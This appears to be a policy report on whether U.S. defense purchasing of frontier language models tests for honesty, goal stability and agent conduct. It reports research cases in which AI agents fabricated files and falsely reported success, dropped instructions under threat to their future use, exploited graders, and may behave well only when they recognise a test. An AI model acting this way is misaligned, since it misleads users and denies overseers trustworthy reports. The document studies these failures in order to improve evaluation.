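# Alignment evaluation in U.S. defense purchasing of frontier language models

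## What alignment tests measure and how the Pentagon buys software

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model pursues what its developer and user intend, rather than how capable it is. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, run these tests themselves and publish many of the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and risks that accompany a release. The U.S. Department of Defense had a task force studying generative AI in 2023, was signing contracts with frontier developers by 2025, and has since made agreements to run their models on classified networks. The question is whether its purchasing rules require any test of a model's honesty, goal stability or conduct as an agent, beyond accuracy tests and the security approval that other software also needs.

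Suppose an intelligence office uses an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, to search several databases and summarize what it finds. Evaluators compare its summaries with ones analysts wrote and find them nearly always right. Each summary ends with a list of the searches supposedly behind it, but some of them never ran, and nobody checks the list against the database logs. The summary may still be correct because the searches that did run found enough. But an analyst who reads that a search of shipping records found nothing will treat that as evidence, even if the search never ran.

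The example is invented, but researchers have recorded similar cases. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend. The label file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The run with the false report scored higher on task completion.

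### What each kind of test looks for

Accuracy is the easiest property to test, because the tester can ask questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), defines accuracy in its glossary as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications over a specific dataset. In security testing, the tester acts as an adversary and tries to corrupt the model's data, steal the model or get past its restrictions with a crafted prompt (a jailbreak). The agent in the example could pass both kinds of test, since its summaries are right and no intruder is involved.

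An honesty evaluation tests whether a model truthfully reports what it believes, including what it has itself done. An answer key is not enough, because the tester also needs evidence of what the model believed when it made the statement. For a question-answering model, that evidence can be its answer to the same question when the prompt gives it no incentive to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to measure honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. They also argue that many benchmarks that claim to measure honesty in fact measure accuracy. This matters to buyers because a vendor could respond to a demand for truthful output with an accuracy score.

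For an agent, the evidence is the execution log, which records every tool call and its result. Zhang and colleagues gave agents everyday tasks in simulated mail, shopping and payment applications, using 477 variants built from 257 tasks. Each variant puts the agent under some pressure, such as an order from an apparent authority, a threat to its future use, a corrupted file or a limit on queries, and has a matching version without the pressure. A separate language model compares every claim the agent made to the user with what the log shows the agent had already seen. The result of code run in one turn counts as known only from the next turn. A report is misleading if it contains a false claim, omits a material fact the agent had seen, or obscures one with evasive wording, so an agent that fails a task and reports the failure is not marked as misleading.

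The rates of misleading reports ranged from zero to about a quarter of judged runs, depending on the model. They deserve some caution because the judging model was also one of the nine models tested. The procedure probably carries over to a defense setting better than the numbers do, but only a buyer who has the logs, and not just the agent's report, can use it.

Such a test may still be needed even if a model is more accurate. In one case study in *DecepEval* (2026), an agent correctly identified a defect in its code but overstated how much it had finished after being warned that an honest report would be penalized. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that could not obtain a document sometimes wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested filename and analyzed it as though they had downloaded it. In both cases, the agents had the correct information, according to their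 logs.

Goal stability is whether a model keeps to its assigned objective under pressure, over long tasks and when it believes nobody is observing it. A tester can run the same task with and without the pressure and compare what the agent did. *AgentDecept* uses a similar paired design, although its purpose is to study what agents report. In one run, a user asked an agent to add items to a playlist and remove others. After a notice threatened its future eligibility, the agent abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. Testing how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved is much harder, because a test is a form of observation. Models may recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can make their behavior in tests a poor guide to their behavior in use.

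Agentic evaluation tests a model's conduct by giving it tools and a task, letting it act over many steps, and checking the log for actions outside its authorized scope, such as opening a database the task did not call for. Conduct is separate from honesty, since an agent could exceed its authority and then truthfully report it.

### From requirement to fielding

An executive order of September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a secondary name, Department of War, which the administration uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) records both names. Congress has not yet put the new name into law, so statutes still use "Department of Defense." A Senate committee advanced the change in June 2026, according to Military Times' *Senate committee backs Department of War name change* (2026),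 and the House passed a defense bill containing it in July, according to Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). Manuals use either name, depending on their date.

A purchase passes through a requirement, a solicitation, an award, test and evaluation, security accreditation and fielding, though the stages overlap in practice. The Pentagon could apply an alignment requirement through the solicitation, a contract clause, an acceptance test, or reporting after delivery.

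The requirement states what some part of the force needs and how well it must work. The department replaced its joint process for writing requirements in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Vendors see the requirement in the solicitation, or call for offers, which sets out what they must submit and how officials will choose among them. A solicitation could ask for honesty and agentic test results, or make a minimum score a condition of award. Delivery speed is already a criterion at this stage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, to get vendors' latest models to users within 30 days of public release. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, quotes the memorandum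 as making this "a primary procurement criterion". Any alignment test a solicitation required would have to fit within those 30 days or start before the release.

The next step is the award, and its legal form determines how a clause can be added. Ordinary contracts fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains standard terms, so the officials who write it can add a new clause to a whole class of contracts at once. An other transaction agreement is a flexible defense agreement, often for prototypes, that is not legally a procurement contract. The Federal Register's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) explains that procurement contract laws and regulations generally do not apply to these agreements, while laws that do not depend on the type of instrument, such as fiscal law, generally do. The two sides start negotiating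 from what *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, calls a "blank sheet of paper". An honesty clause enters such an agreement if one side proposes it and the other accepts, or if Congress passes a law that also covers these agreements.

This matters for frontier models because software purchases have been moving to other transactions. GAO found that the department's obligations through them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programs on the department's software acquisition pathway. OpenAI's 2025 award from the CDAO, worth up to $200 million, was a prototype agreement of this type, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The argument for these agreements is that they attract companies that would otherwise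 avoid government-specific terms, but GAO says they could reduce accountability and transparency. Congress gets advance notice only of agreements above $500 million, so one the size of OpenAI's can go ahead without it.

An acceptance test is a check that a product must pass before the buyer takes it or orders more. Prototype agreements are a natural place for one because, according to DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, each must state the conditions for successful completion. If the department awarded the prototype competitively and the agreement provided for it, success can lead to a production award with no further competition. An official must determine in writing that the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the success metrics in the agreement, or achieved a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. An honesty score could be one of the metrics.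 Any one of these grounds is enough, however, so a model that missed the score could still go into production on another ground unless the agreement's wording prevented it.

Test and evaluation is the defense term for the trials that show whether a system performs and is fit for use. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers it for AI. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its users under realistic conditions. For this stage, *DoD Manual 5000.101* includes many practices familiar from alignment testing. Testers hold back an independent dataset that the developer never sees. They measure how often the system performs unintended tasks and whether users can recognize unexpected behavior, and they help draft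 contracts that give the government access to trained models and training methods. They must also evaluate systems against the department's five AI ethical principles of 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

But the manual expressly excludes generative AI, including frontier language models. Its drafters left generative AI for an update once test procedures mature. The Pentagon's operational test office has since committed, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), to overhaul test policy and manuals and to integrate contractor, developmental and operational testing more closely. The report's introduction does not indicate whether the new manuals will cover language models.

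Research funded by the department could help fill the gap. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective of testing a language model as finding out whether it can generate correct, contextually relevant responses. It adds eleven quality attributes, including reliability, robustness, security, fairness and safety, but honesty is not among them. It also matches the frequency of testing to how the department gets the model: continuous for one it builds itself, periodic for one it fine-tunes, and a single acceptance test for one it buys off the shelf. A single test is a poor fit with the 30-day rule for frontier models, because if the vendor keeps replacing the model with its newest release, the results will soon describe a model no longer in use.

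Security accreditation, which the department calls an authorization to operate, is formal approval that a system is secure enough to run on a given government network. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, and an approval for the Army's office network does not carry over to devices in the field. In an act signed in December 2025, before Courtney's paper appeared in April 2026, Congress ordered mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted software. The act also required the department to write a security policy for AI that addresses jailbreaks and data poisoning, among other risks. These measures are aimed at attackers, but an agent can make up a search without an attacker's help. It can do so on a fully accredited network, and its false report may not trigger a security alarm.

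A requirement at fielding, when users receive the system, would oblige the vendor or the using office to report cases in which a model deceived a user or went beyond its scope. Such reporting suits alignment failures because some may appear only in long use or outside a test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* shows what the government's part of this duty could look like. Under it, testers document unexpected outcomes in operation and support ways of reverting to an earlier version when performance goes wrong. That duty also excludes generative AI. A reporting rule depends on someone keeping and reading the logs, because a user can't tell from a model's report of a search whether the search ran.

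### Five questions for each case

An alignment requirement could appear in six places on the public record: the department's own tests, its contracts with developers, a standard clause on "truth-seeking" models, a statute of December 2025, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 and a group of pending bills. Outsiders can check only public documents, and many agreements are unpublished or classified. Where the public documents contain no requirement, the finding is "no public requirement found", because a private one may exist. The same five questions apply to every case.

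1. Which property does the test or rule examine? Words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" can refer to accuracy, to security or to honesty, and the answer depends on what the tester would measure. For the intelligence agent it would have to be honesty about its own actions.
2. Who examines it? It may be the developer, the department, or an outside body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models under agreements with developers. Whoever it is needs the agent's logs.
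3. Against what pass mark? A test without one produces information that an official is free to ignore. A pass mark might be a maximum share of runs in which the agent claims a search that the log does not contain.
4. Does it bind? A guidebook advises, while a contract clause or a statute obliges. Department policy lies somewhere between, because the January 2026 memorandum also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute.
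5. What follows failure? The department could refuse delivery, withhold payment, order a repair, withdraw the model from a network or do nothing. A rule that leaves this unstated leaves it to whichever official wants the system in use.

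## The Pentagon's own tests of language models, 2023–2026

Since 2023, the Pentagon's own efforts to test language models have consisted of a task force, a benchmark contract, four advisory frameworks, a red-teaming exercise in military medicine and a request to industry for a general testing system. Public accounts of these efforts describe tests of accuracy, bias, resistance to attack and, from 2026, the work of agents. They mention no test of whether a model reports its own actions truthfully, and no benchmark that counts how often an agent exceeds its authorized scope.

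### Task Force Lima and its successor

Pentagon leaders created Task Force Lima in 2023 and placed it in the CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing*, they wanted it to help the department understand, assess and deploy generative AI faster. That assessment did not have to involve testing models against a standard, since a task force can also assess a technology by asking which units want it and for what.

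The CDAO closed the task force near the end of 2024. In mid-December it launched the Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed the delivery of proven and new capabilities across the department, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*. The CDAO was also running a program on AI assurance, the work of establishing that a system can be relied on, so the lack of any mention of assessment in that description of the cell is only weak evidence that testing had lost ground. A spokesperson called the assurance program's red-teaming "complementary" to the cell's efforts to speed adoption. But when one program delivers models and another tests them, a bad result delays delivery only if someone has the authority to act on it, and neither article mentions such authority.

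### Scale AI's benchmarks

In February 2024 the CDAO gave Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, a one-year contract to work out how the department should test large language models. Scale was to write benchmarks for defense uses and build them into a testing platform, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD AI Office Partners with Scale AI to Create Benchmark Tests* (2024). One intended use was organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write after an operation or exercise.

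A language model's answers are harder to score than the output of older AI systems. If a program sorts pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, testers can hold back some labeled pictures, show them to the program and count its mistakes. A language model asked the same question five times may give five factually accurate answers that differ in meaning because their sentences are structured differently. Scale planned to build the reference material by hand. Department insiders would help write pairs of prompts and responses, and layers of reviewers would check that each response was as good as one expected from a human in the military. Scale would keep these pairs as a holdout set, run existing models against them, and write model cards, short documents that describe where a model works best and how well it performs. Officials hoped to automate much of this so that each new model would come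 with some baseline estimate of where it would probably start to fail.

The plan lists "truthfulness" as a topic for the datasets, along with world knowledge. This is the closest any of the department's early instruments came to an honesty evaluation, but it probably measured accuracy instead. A reference answer shows whether a response is correct, but not whether the model believed what it wrote, which is why Ren and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy in their own benchmark. Suppose a model summarizes five after-action reports correctly and adds that it checked each one for equipment failures. A reviewer can compare the summary with the reference but can't verify the added claim, because a prompt-and-response pair contains no record of what the model did.

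Testers could have used the same dataset to test honesty by writing a second version of each prompt that gives the model a reason to slant its answer, such as a commander who plainly wants good news, and comparing the two responses. DefenseScoop's account of the contract doesn't describe a step like this.

In the final part of the plan, models in use after testing would eventually alert CDAO officials when they began to stray from the domains in which Scale had tested them. The alert would warn officials that the benchmark scores no longer applied. This would help more with accuracy than with conduct, because an agent can exceed its authority within a familiar domain. For example, if an agent tested on logistics data opened a logistics database that its user had no permission to read, it would not trigger the alert.

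Scale's independence is also open to some question. DefenseScoop lists Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Scale's partners, and a test of leading language models would probably include theirs. A buyer comparing vendors would want to know about these partnerships, though they alone are not a reason to distrust the results, since a testing company with no ties to developers would know less about their models. The account also relies on Scale's statement at the start of the contract, which is evidence of what the company intended, not of what the CDAO received.

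### The CDAO's four frameworks

Three months later the CDAO announced frameworks for testing any AI system, including language models. *CDAO Test and Evaluation Strategy Frameworks* (CDAO, 2024) describes four of them, each for a different level at which a system can fail.

- The model framework covers the AI model itself, with its data and algorithms. Testers look at data integrity, bias, resilience and drift, which is the decline in performance that can follow when the data in use differ from the data in testing.
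- The human systems integration framework covers the people who use the system: how far they trust it, how much mental effort it takes, and how transparent it is to them.
- The systems integration framework covers the AI as one component among others. The properties are functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security.
- The operational framework covers performance in realistic conditions, under the three traditional headings of military testing: effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

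The announcement does not mention deception, goals or agents, though the frameworks are longer and may well mention one of these. In early 2024 the CDAO was testing models on text tasks, such as sorting reports, so an omission would be understandable.

A program office might mistake several of the listed properties for alignment because they are similar to it. Drift, for example, resembles a loss of goal stability, since in both cases a system stops doing what it did in testing. But testers measure drift across many inputs over weeks or months, while goal stability can fail within one task. In the playlist case that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agent dropped half of its instructions after a single threatening notice. Monitoring for drift would miss such failures unless they became common enough to lower the average.

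Transparency and trust are even more closely related. The intelligence agent that lists its searches at the end of each summary appears transparent, and analysts would probably rate it more trustworthy than one that gave no list. But if some of those searches never ran, the list leads analysts to trust the agent more than they should. A measure of user trust is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how often the system deserves that trust, which for an agent comes from its logs.

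The model framework is difficult to apply to a frontier model. Checking the integrity of the training data requires access to them, and a commercial model's training data belong to its developer, so the department would have to negotiate for access in the award. Testers are therefore likely to focus mostly on properties they can check from outside, such as bias in the output.

All four documents are advice. The CDAO's own resource page gives each of them the subtitle "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy". That page, the CDAO's current guide to testing, lists questions for each program to answer, such as whether it has feedback loops for refining its models and how it documents its results. It also offers software from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a program that supplies tools for testing models and making the tests reproducible. In 2024 the CDAO called the frameworks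 a first step and promised guidebooks and analyses of specialized subjects. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, published in February 2025, devotes a section to the frameworks, so they reached engineers beyond the CDAO. Operational testers received a manual with the force of policy in December 2024, but it excludes generative AI, so only advice applied to frontier language models.

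### Red-teaming in military medicine

In January 2025 the department announced that the CDAO had completed a red-teaming exercise on the use of language models in military medicine. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The office ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, under its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They tested three well-known language models in two roles, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. They used fictional patients to protect real patients.

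Participants recorded over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to patients' demographics and could affect the military's healthcare system, but declined to say much more. Without the number of conversations, readers can't calculate a failure rate, and without the models' names, buyers can't use the findings to choose between vendors. The spokesperson said the organizers had masked the names to prevent bias during the evaluation. That is a sound reason to hide them from participants, but it doesn't explain why they stayed hidden after the exercise.

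Officials expected the exercise to yield benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools "for alignment with performance expectations". "Alignment" here means that a product performs as the buyer expects. An accurate, unbiased product could meet that standard, so the phrase does not commit officials to testing what goals a model pursues.

Still, the note-summarizing task came closer to an honesty test than the exercise required. The clinical record is in the prompt, so if a summary leaves out a drug allergy that appears in the record, a tester can prove that the model had access to it. One of the conditions Zhang and colleagues use to identify a misleading report is that it omits a material fact the agent had seen. To find out whether the model omitted the allergy by mistake or because something in the prompt rewarded a clean summary, a tester would also need to run a paired version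 of the prompt without the reward. The clinicians could have judged which omissions matter, which is the part that automated scoring does worst.

The CDAO planned a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. The spokesperson added that if the two medical uses counted as "covered AI" under the White House's then-current national security memorandum, its risk management practices would apply to them when fielded. Any such duty would come from the White House's rules and apply to the use, and the exercise itself imposed no duties on the three developers.

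### Mystic Depot

On March 11, 2026, three months after Congress ordered the department to write an assessment framework for AI models, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology quickly, published a solicitation called Mystic Depot. Its partner was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. They wanted a set of government benchmarks and an evaluation harness to run them, meaning software that connects to an AI model, gives it tasks and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes the aim as a "vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system against government-defined criteria".

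The harness in the solicitation has five main parts. An interface connects to the model, an execution engine runs the tasks, a third component measures and scores, and a fourth writes the reports. The fifth monitors continuously and automatically brings in new models for testing. The whole system must work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on networks with no outside connection. A system like this would suit the 30-day rule better than a single acceptance test.

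The harness was also the first of the department's instruments to include agents explicitly. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, it should support agentic and adversarial evaluations as well as ones with a human in the loop. Peck, in Military Times, lists the safe auditing of AI agents among its purposes. Auditing an agent requires a record of its steps, so the harness would probably produce the logs needed for an honesty or scope test. The benchmarks determine whether those logs are scored for either.

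Under the solicitation, vendors building a benchmark first find out from users which capabilities matter for a mission, then break each capability into tasks small enough to measure, write realistic scenarios and define the scoring. They use open models, whose weights anyone can download, to set a fair baseline, and they show that the benchmark is valid and can distinguish good performance from poor. The benchmarks must not favor any architecture or vendor. Because this procedure starts with capabilities, it produces a list of things the system should be able to do. It may miss limits on what the system does, such as staying within authorized scope, because users asked what they need from a summarizing agent may not think to mention them. A tester could add honesty at the scoring stage by comparing the agent's account of its work with the log. The public accounts of the solicitation neither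 list this comparison as a requirement nor rule it out.

Officials asked in the solicitation for a simulation of degraded networks, to see whether an AI system keeps working when its connection is poor or intermittent. The stated purpose is resilience, but the simulation would also suit a test of honesty. Agents in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* made up documents when they couldn't obtain the real ones, and a broken connection is a good way to put an agent in that position. An agent that loses its link to a database and invents a result may look more resilient than one that stops and reports the failure, so a harness that scores only the finished product could reward the fabrication.

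Subject experts are to assess workload, usability and mission performance with humans alone, AI alone and the two together. An agent's false report could hurt performance in the combined condition, for example if the agent says a search of shipping records found nothing when it never ran the search, and an analyst stops looking for the ship. This would happen only in scenarios where the search would have changed the result. In the others, the team succeeds despite the false report, so testers who count successes won't notice it. Military planners have good reason to care most about mission outcomes, but testers who look only at outcomes will be slow to discover that an agent's reports can't be trusted.

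The solicitation also requires the benchmarks to show "gaming resistance", presumably because scores on a benchmark that is easy to game overstate ability. When CAISI searched the logs of its own agent evaluations, it found models that had obtained solutions they should not have had and models that had exploited the grader instead of doing the task. In an alignment evaluation, gaming is itself a result, because an agent that cheats a grader has departed from what its user intended. A harness that keeps such runs out of the scores should at least count them. Gaming resistance also does not cover evaluation awareness, because the log will show no misbehavior if a model recognizes a test and behaves well until it ends.

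Earlier Pentagon-sponsored research anticipated some of the difficulty. In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), the Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried out a harness on radio-frequency machine learning and large language models. It concluded that a harness could speed up the development of test methods, and that the more demanding version would need further study of metrics, datasets and how to balance results on several tasks "with possibly competing objectives". Honesty and task completion can compete, as they did in the return-label task that Zhang and colleagues set, so evaluators who combine the two into one score have to decide how heavily to penalize a false report.

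Mystic Depot uses a commercial solutions opening, in which the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) publishes a problem and companies propose solutions. The DIU explains in its standing solicitation that such a notice is broader than a traditional one, that it may select vendors whose solutions show greater potential for its mission, and that it uses other transaction agreements. A vendor could therefore also propose honesty benchmarks without being asked for them. Companies had thirteen days to respond, until March 24. No public award was found, so the winner and the contents of any finished benchmark are unknown. The DIU may have chosen a vendor without announcing it.

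The department's research does mention deception by name. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, has invited proposals for simulated auctions and markets in which several AI agents act at once. DARPA says these testbeds allow for social strategies "such as deception and collaboration". Researchers would score the agents on market efficiency and build classifiers to detect biases in their behavior. The testbeds permit deception because their purpose is to observe what agents do, and an agent that profits from it would presumably score well. In June 2026 DARPA (2026) also published a set of research challenges on explaining why models behave as they do, by examining them both internally and from outside, and on extending those methods to complex agentic systems. Such tools could one day help provide evidence of what a model believed,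 which is the hardest part of an honesty evaluation, but neither DARPA effort sets a condition on a purchase.

### Pass marks and consequences

The remaining questions have short answers, set out below for the four instruments that test models or tell testers how to.

| Instrument | Examiner | Public pass mark | Duty on the developer | Stated result of a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI benchmarks, 2024 | Scale AI, with department reviewers | None; reference answers at the level of a human in the military | None | A model card noting where the model is weak |
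| CDAO frameworks, 2024 | Each program's own testers | None in the announcement | None; advice to testers | None in the announcement |
| Medical red-teaming, announced 2025 | Clinicians and healthcare analysts | None | None | Material for a playbook and later benchmarks |
| Mystic Depot, 2026 | Government users of a vendor's harness | For the benchmark builders to define | None in public accounts | A report that decision-makers can act on |

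A test without a pass mark can still affect a purchase. An official who sees a poor model card may choose another vendor, and the department could write a harness score into the success metrics of a prototype agreement. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that the use of test results should not depend on individual officials. It says the department lacks standardized and enforceable AI safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. It proposes a benchmarking hub led by the CDAO and the DIU, and suggests applying the tests through Tradewinds, one of the department's rapid buying platforms. If Mystic Depot succeeds, it would supply standardized benchmarks. Making them enforceable would need a rule that no one can field a model without a score, and no public requirement of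 that kind was found in the department's own test instruments.

The proposal is about benchmarks in general, and so is most of the outside criticism. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that neither Silicon Valley nor the Pentagon can easily tell decision-makers whether AI works in the real world. If the department acted on all of this criticism, it would have much better evidence on performance but might still have none on whether an agent's account of its work is true.

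### Who is left to do the testing

Any new requirement would need people to carry it out. In 2025 the department cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half, according to Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. The office is responsible for the operational testing manual and independently checks that systems work in the field before the services rely on them.

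Khlaaf made the point while criticizing the CDAO's awards that year to four frontier developers. She argued that testing and risk assessment typically take far longer than those contracts allowed, and that the cut was a signal for faster adoption without the process that has existed since the 1980s. Based on published evaluations, she judged that the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual defense thresholds for systems in critical military support. She also considered commercial models a greater security threat than purpose-built military ones, and said that independent confirmation of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for such systems.

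She allowed that experimental projects and research might not need these tests. That exception has some force because OpenAI's award was a prototype agreement, and a prototype is partly a way to find out whether something works. But she argued that the project went beyond an experiment, because the CDAO's announcement described using the models on critical national security challenges. Whether the exception applies depends largely on what the department did with the models after the award, since a prototype that moves straight into daily use has in effect skipped a stage.

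Her claim about time is harder to assess, since she gave no durations. It is most plausible for operational testing, where testers have to schedule soldiers or analysts to use a system and arrange realistic conditions. Automated tests in simulated applications, like those of Zhang and colleagues, should take much less time once built, and Mystic Depot relies on a similar expectation. Building the tests takes longer than running them. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, describes the methods and tools for testing AI as still emerging and comprehensive testing as a challenge for many AI systems. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves time to run an existing honesty benchmark but hardly any to design a new one.

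Khlaaf cited Grok, the model made by xAI, one of the four companies, as an example of a risk that faster purchasing overlooks. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in public posts after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. She concluded that a company, or an adversary, can steer a model toward a particular view at any time. The case is also a good argument against relying on a single test at delivery, because a model's behavior can change without any change to its weights. A department that tested Grok in June would have learned little about how it behaved in July. Repeating the test after every change would catch this, provided the vendor has to report changes to the prompt.

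Cutting the office's staff by about half probably did little to reduce the testing of language models in 2025, because the office's manual already excluded them. The cut is more likely to affect the promised overhaul of the manuals.

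## The 2025 developer contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2025, the year the department halved its operational test office, the CDAO made agreements with four frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public terms of these and later agreements deal mostly with money, networks and permitted uses. The only public testing requirement found is in an OpenAI agreement of February 2026, and it covers only AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A disagreement over permitted uses led Anthropic to sue the department, and the court record gives the fullest public account of how the department tests a frontier model before using it.

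### The July 2025 awards

The CDAO (2025) announced the four awards on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions. A ceiling is the most the department can spend under an agreement, so CDO Magazine (2025) overstated the awards by reporting that the department was providing each company with $200 million. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the CDAO wanted to go beyond the generative AI that Task Force Lima had studied for almost 18 months. That shift made honesty and scope more important.

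The legal form of the awards is only partly clear. The CDAO called them contract awards and said it had used its "organic acquisition authority", a term that could cover several kinds of agreement. OpenAI's was a prototype other transaction agreement. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, describes all four as two-year contracts for prototypes. A newsletter article, *Pentagon Awards AI Contracts to OpenAI, xAI, Google, and Anthropic*, places all four under a single other transaction arrangement made through the Tradewinds buying platform, but no official confirmation was found. If the article is right, any test of model behavior would probably be among the agreements' success metrics, none of which is public.

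The CDAO did not mention testing in its announcement. CDO Magazine reported that the partnerships aim to facilitate technical evaluations and red-teaming, which may come from another statement by officials or be the magazine's own interpretation. That aim does not require a company to pass an evaluation.

More is known about Anthropic's award because of the lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security approvals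 for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. The clearance and approvals concern the security of the company and its systems rather than the conduct of the model.

Each time Anthropic supplied a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations before approving it for operational use. Evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its responses with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations and only responded to the department's feedback. This account comes from evidence Anthropic submitted, which the government did not rebut.

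This is the closest thing on the public record to a behavioral test that a frontier model had to pass before the department used it. The evaluators were independent of the developer, and approval depended on their evaluation, at least in practice. The passing standard is not public, nor is any rule that required the evaluation. Lin's description doesn't mention evaluators reading execution logs, which an honesty test of an agent would require, but they may have done so.

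### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

GenAI.mil is the Department of War's general AI platform. In January 2026, Hegseth made it one of seven priority projects to give all three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every classification level. The department reported in its May 1, 2026 release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that over 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents.

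Many of those agents may be simple assistants that never access a database. But even a small error rate matters at this scale. If 200,000 agents each completed one task and 1% misreported what they had done, users would receive 2,000 false reports. We found no public figure for how often agents on the platform misreport their work or exceed their scope.

Companies on GenAI.mil had to accept broad terms of use. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. In fall 2025, Anthropic began talks about putting Claude on the platform, and its dispute with the Pentagon started during those talks.

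On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, for information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7 networks, for highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Some of these firms mainly supply chips or cloud services, so the agreements presumably differ in what each company must deliver. The announcement contains nothing about testing. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News (*Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*), but the contracts are not public.

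In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full language of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She complained that the department had offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model that outsiders could test, although the department may have had private access to one. On testing, she asked how the department compares "the accuracy and soundness" of different companies' models. "Soundness" might include honesty, but an official could answer her fully with accuracy scores.

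OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use on February 28, 2026, and has published part of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause allows use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The agreement bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Citing DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, it also requires any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment, to ensure that it performs as intended in realistic conditions.

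The testing clause is contractually binding, but it restates a policy the department already had. It does not specify who does the testing or what counts as passing. A program that puts an OpenAI model into a drone would have to test it, but an office that uses the same model to search databases and write summaries probably would not. Testers could read "perform as intended" to include honesty, since a false report is not an intended result.

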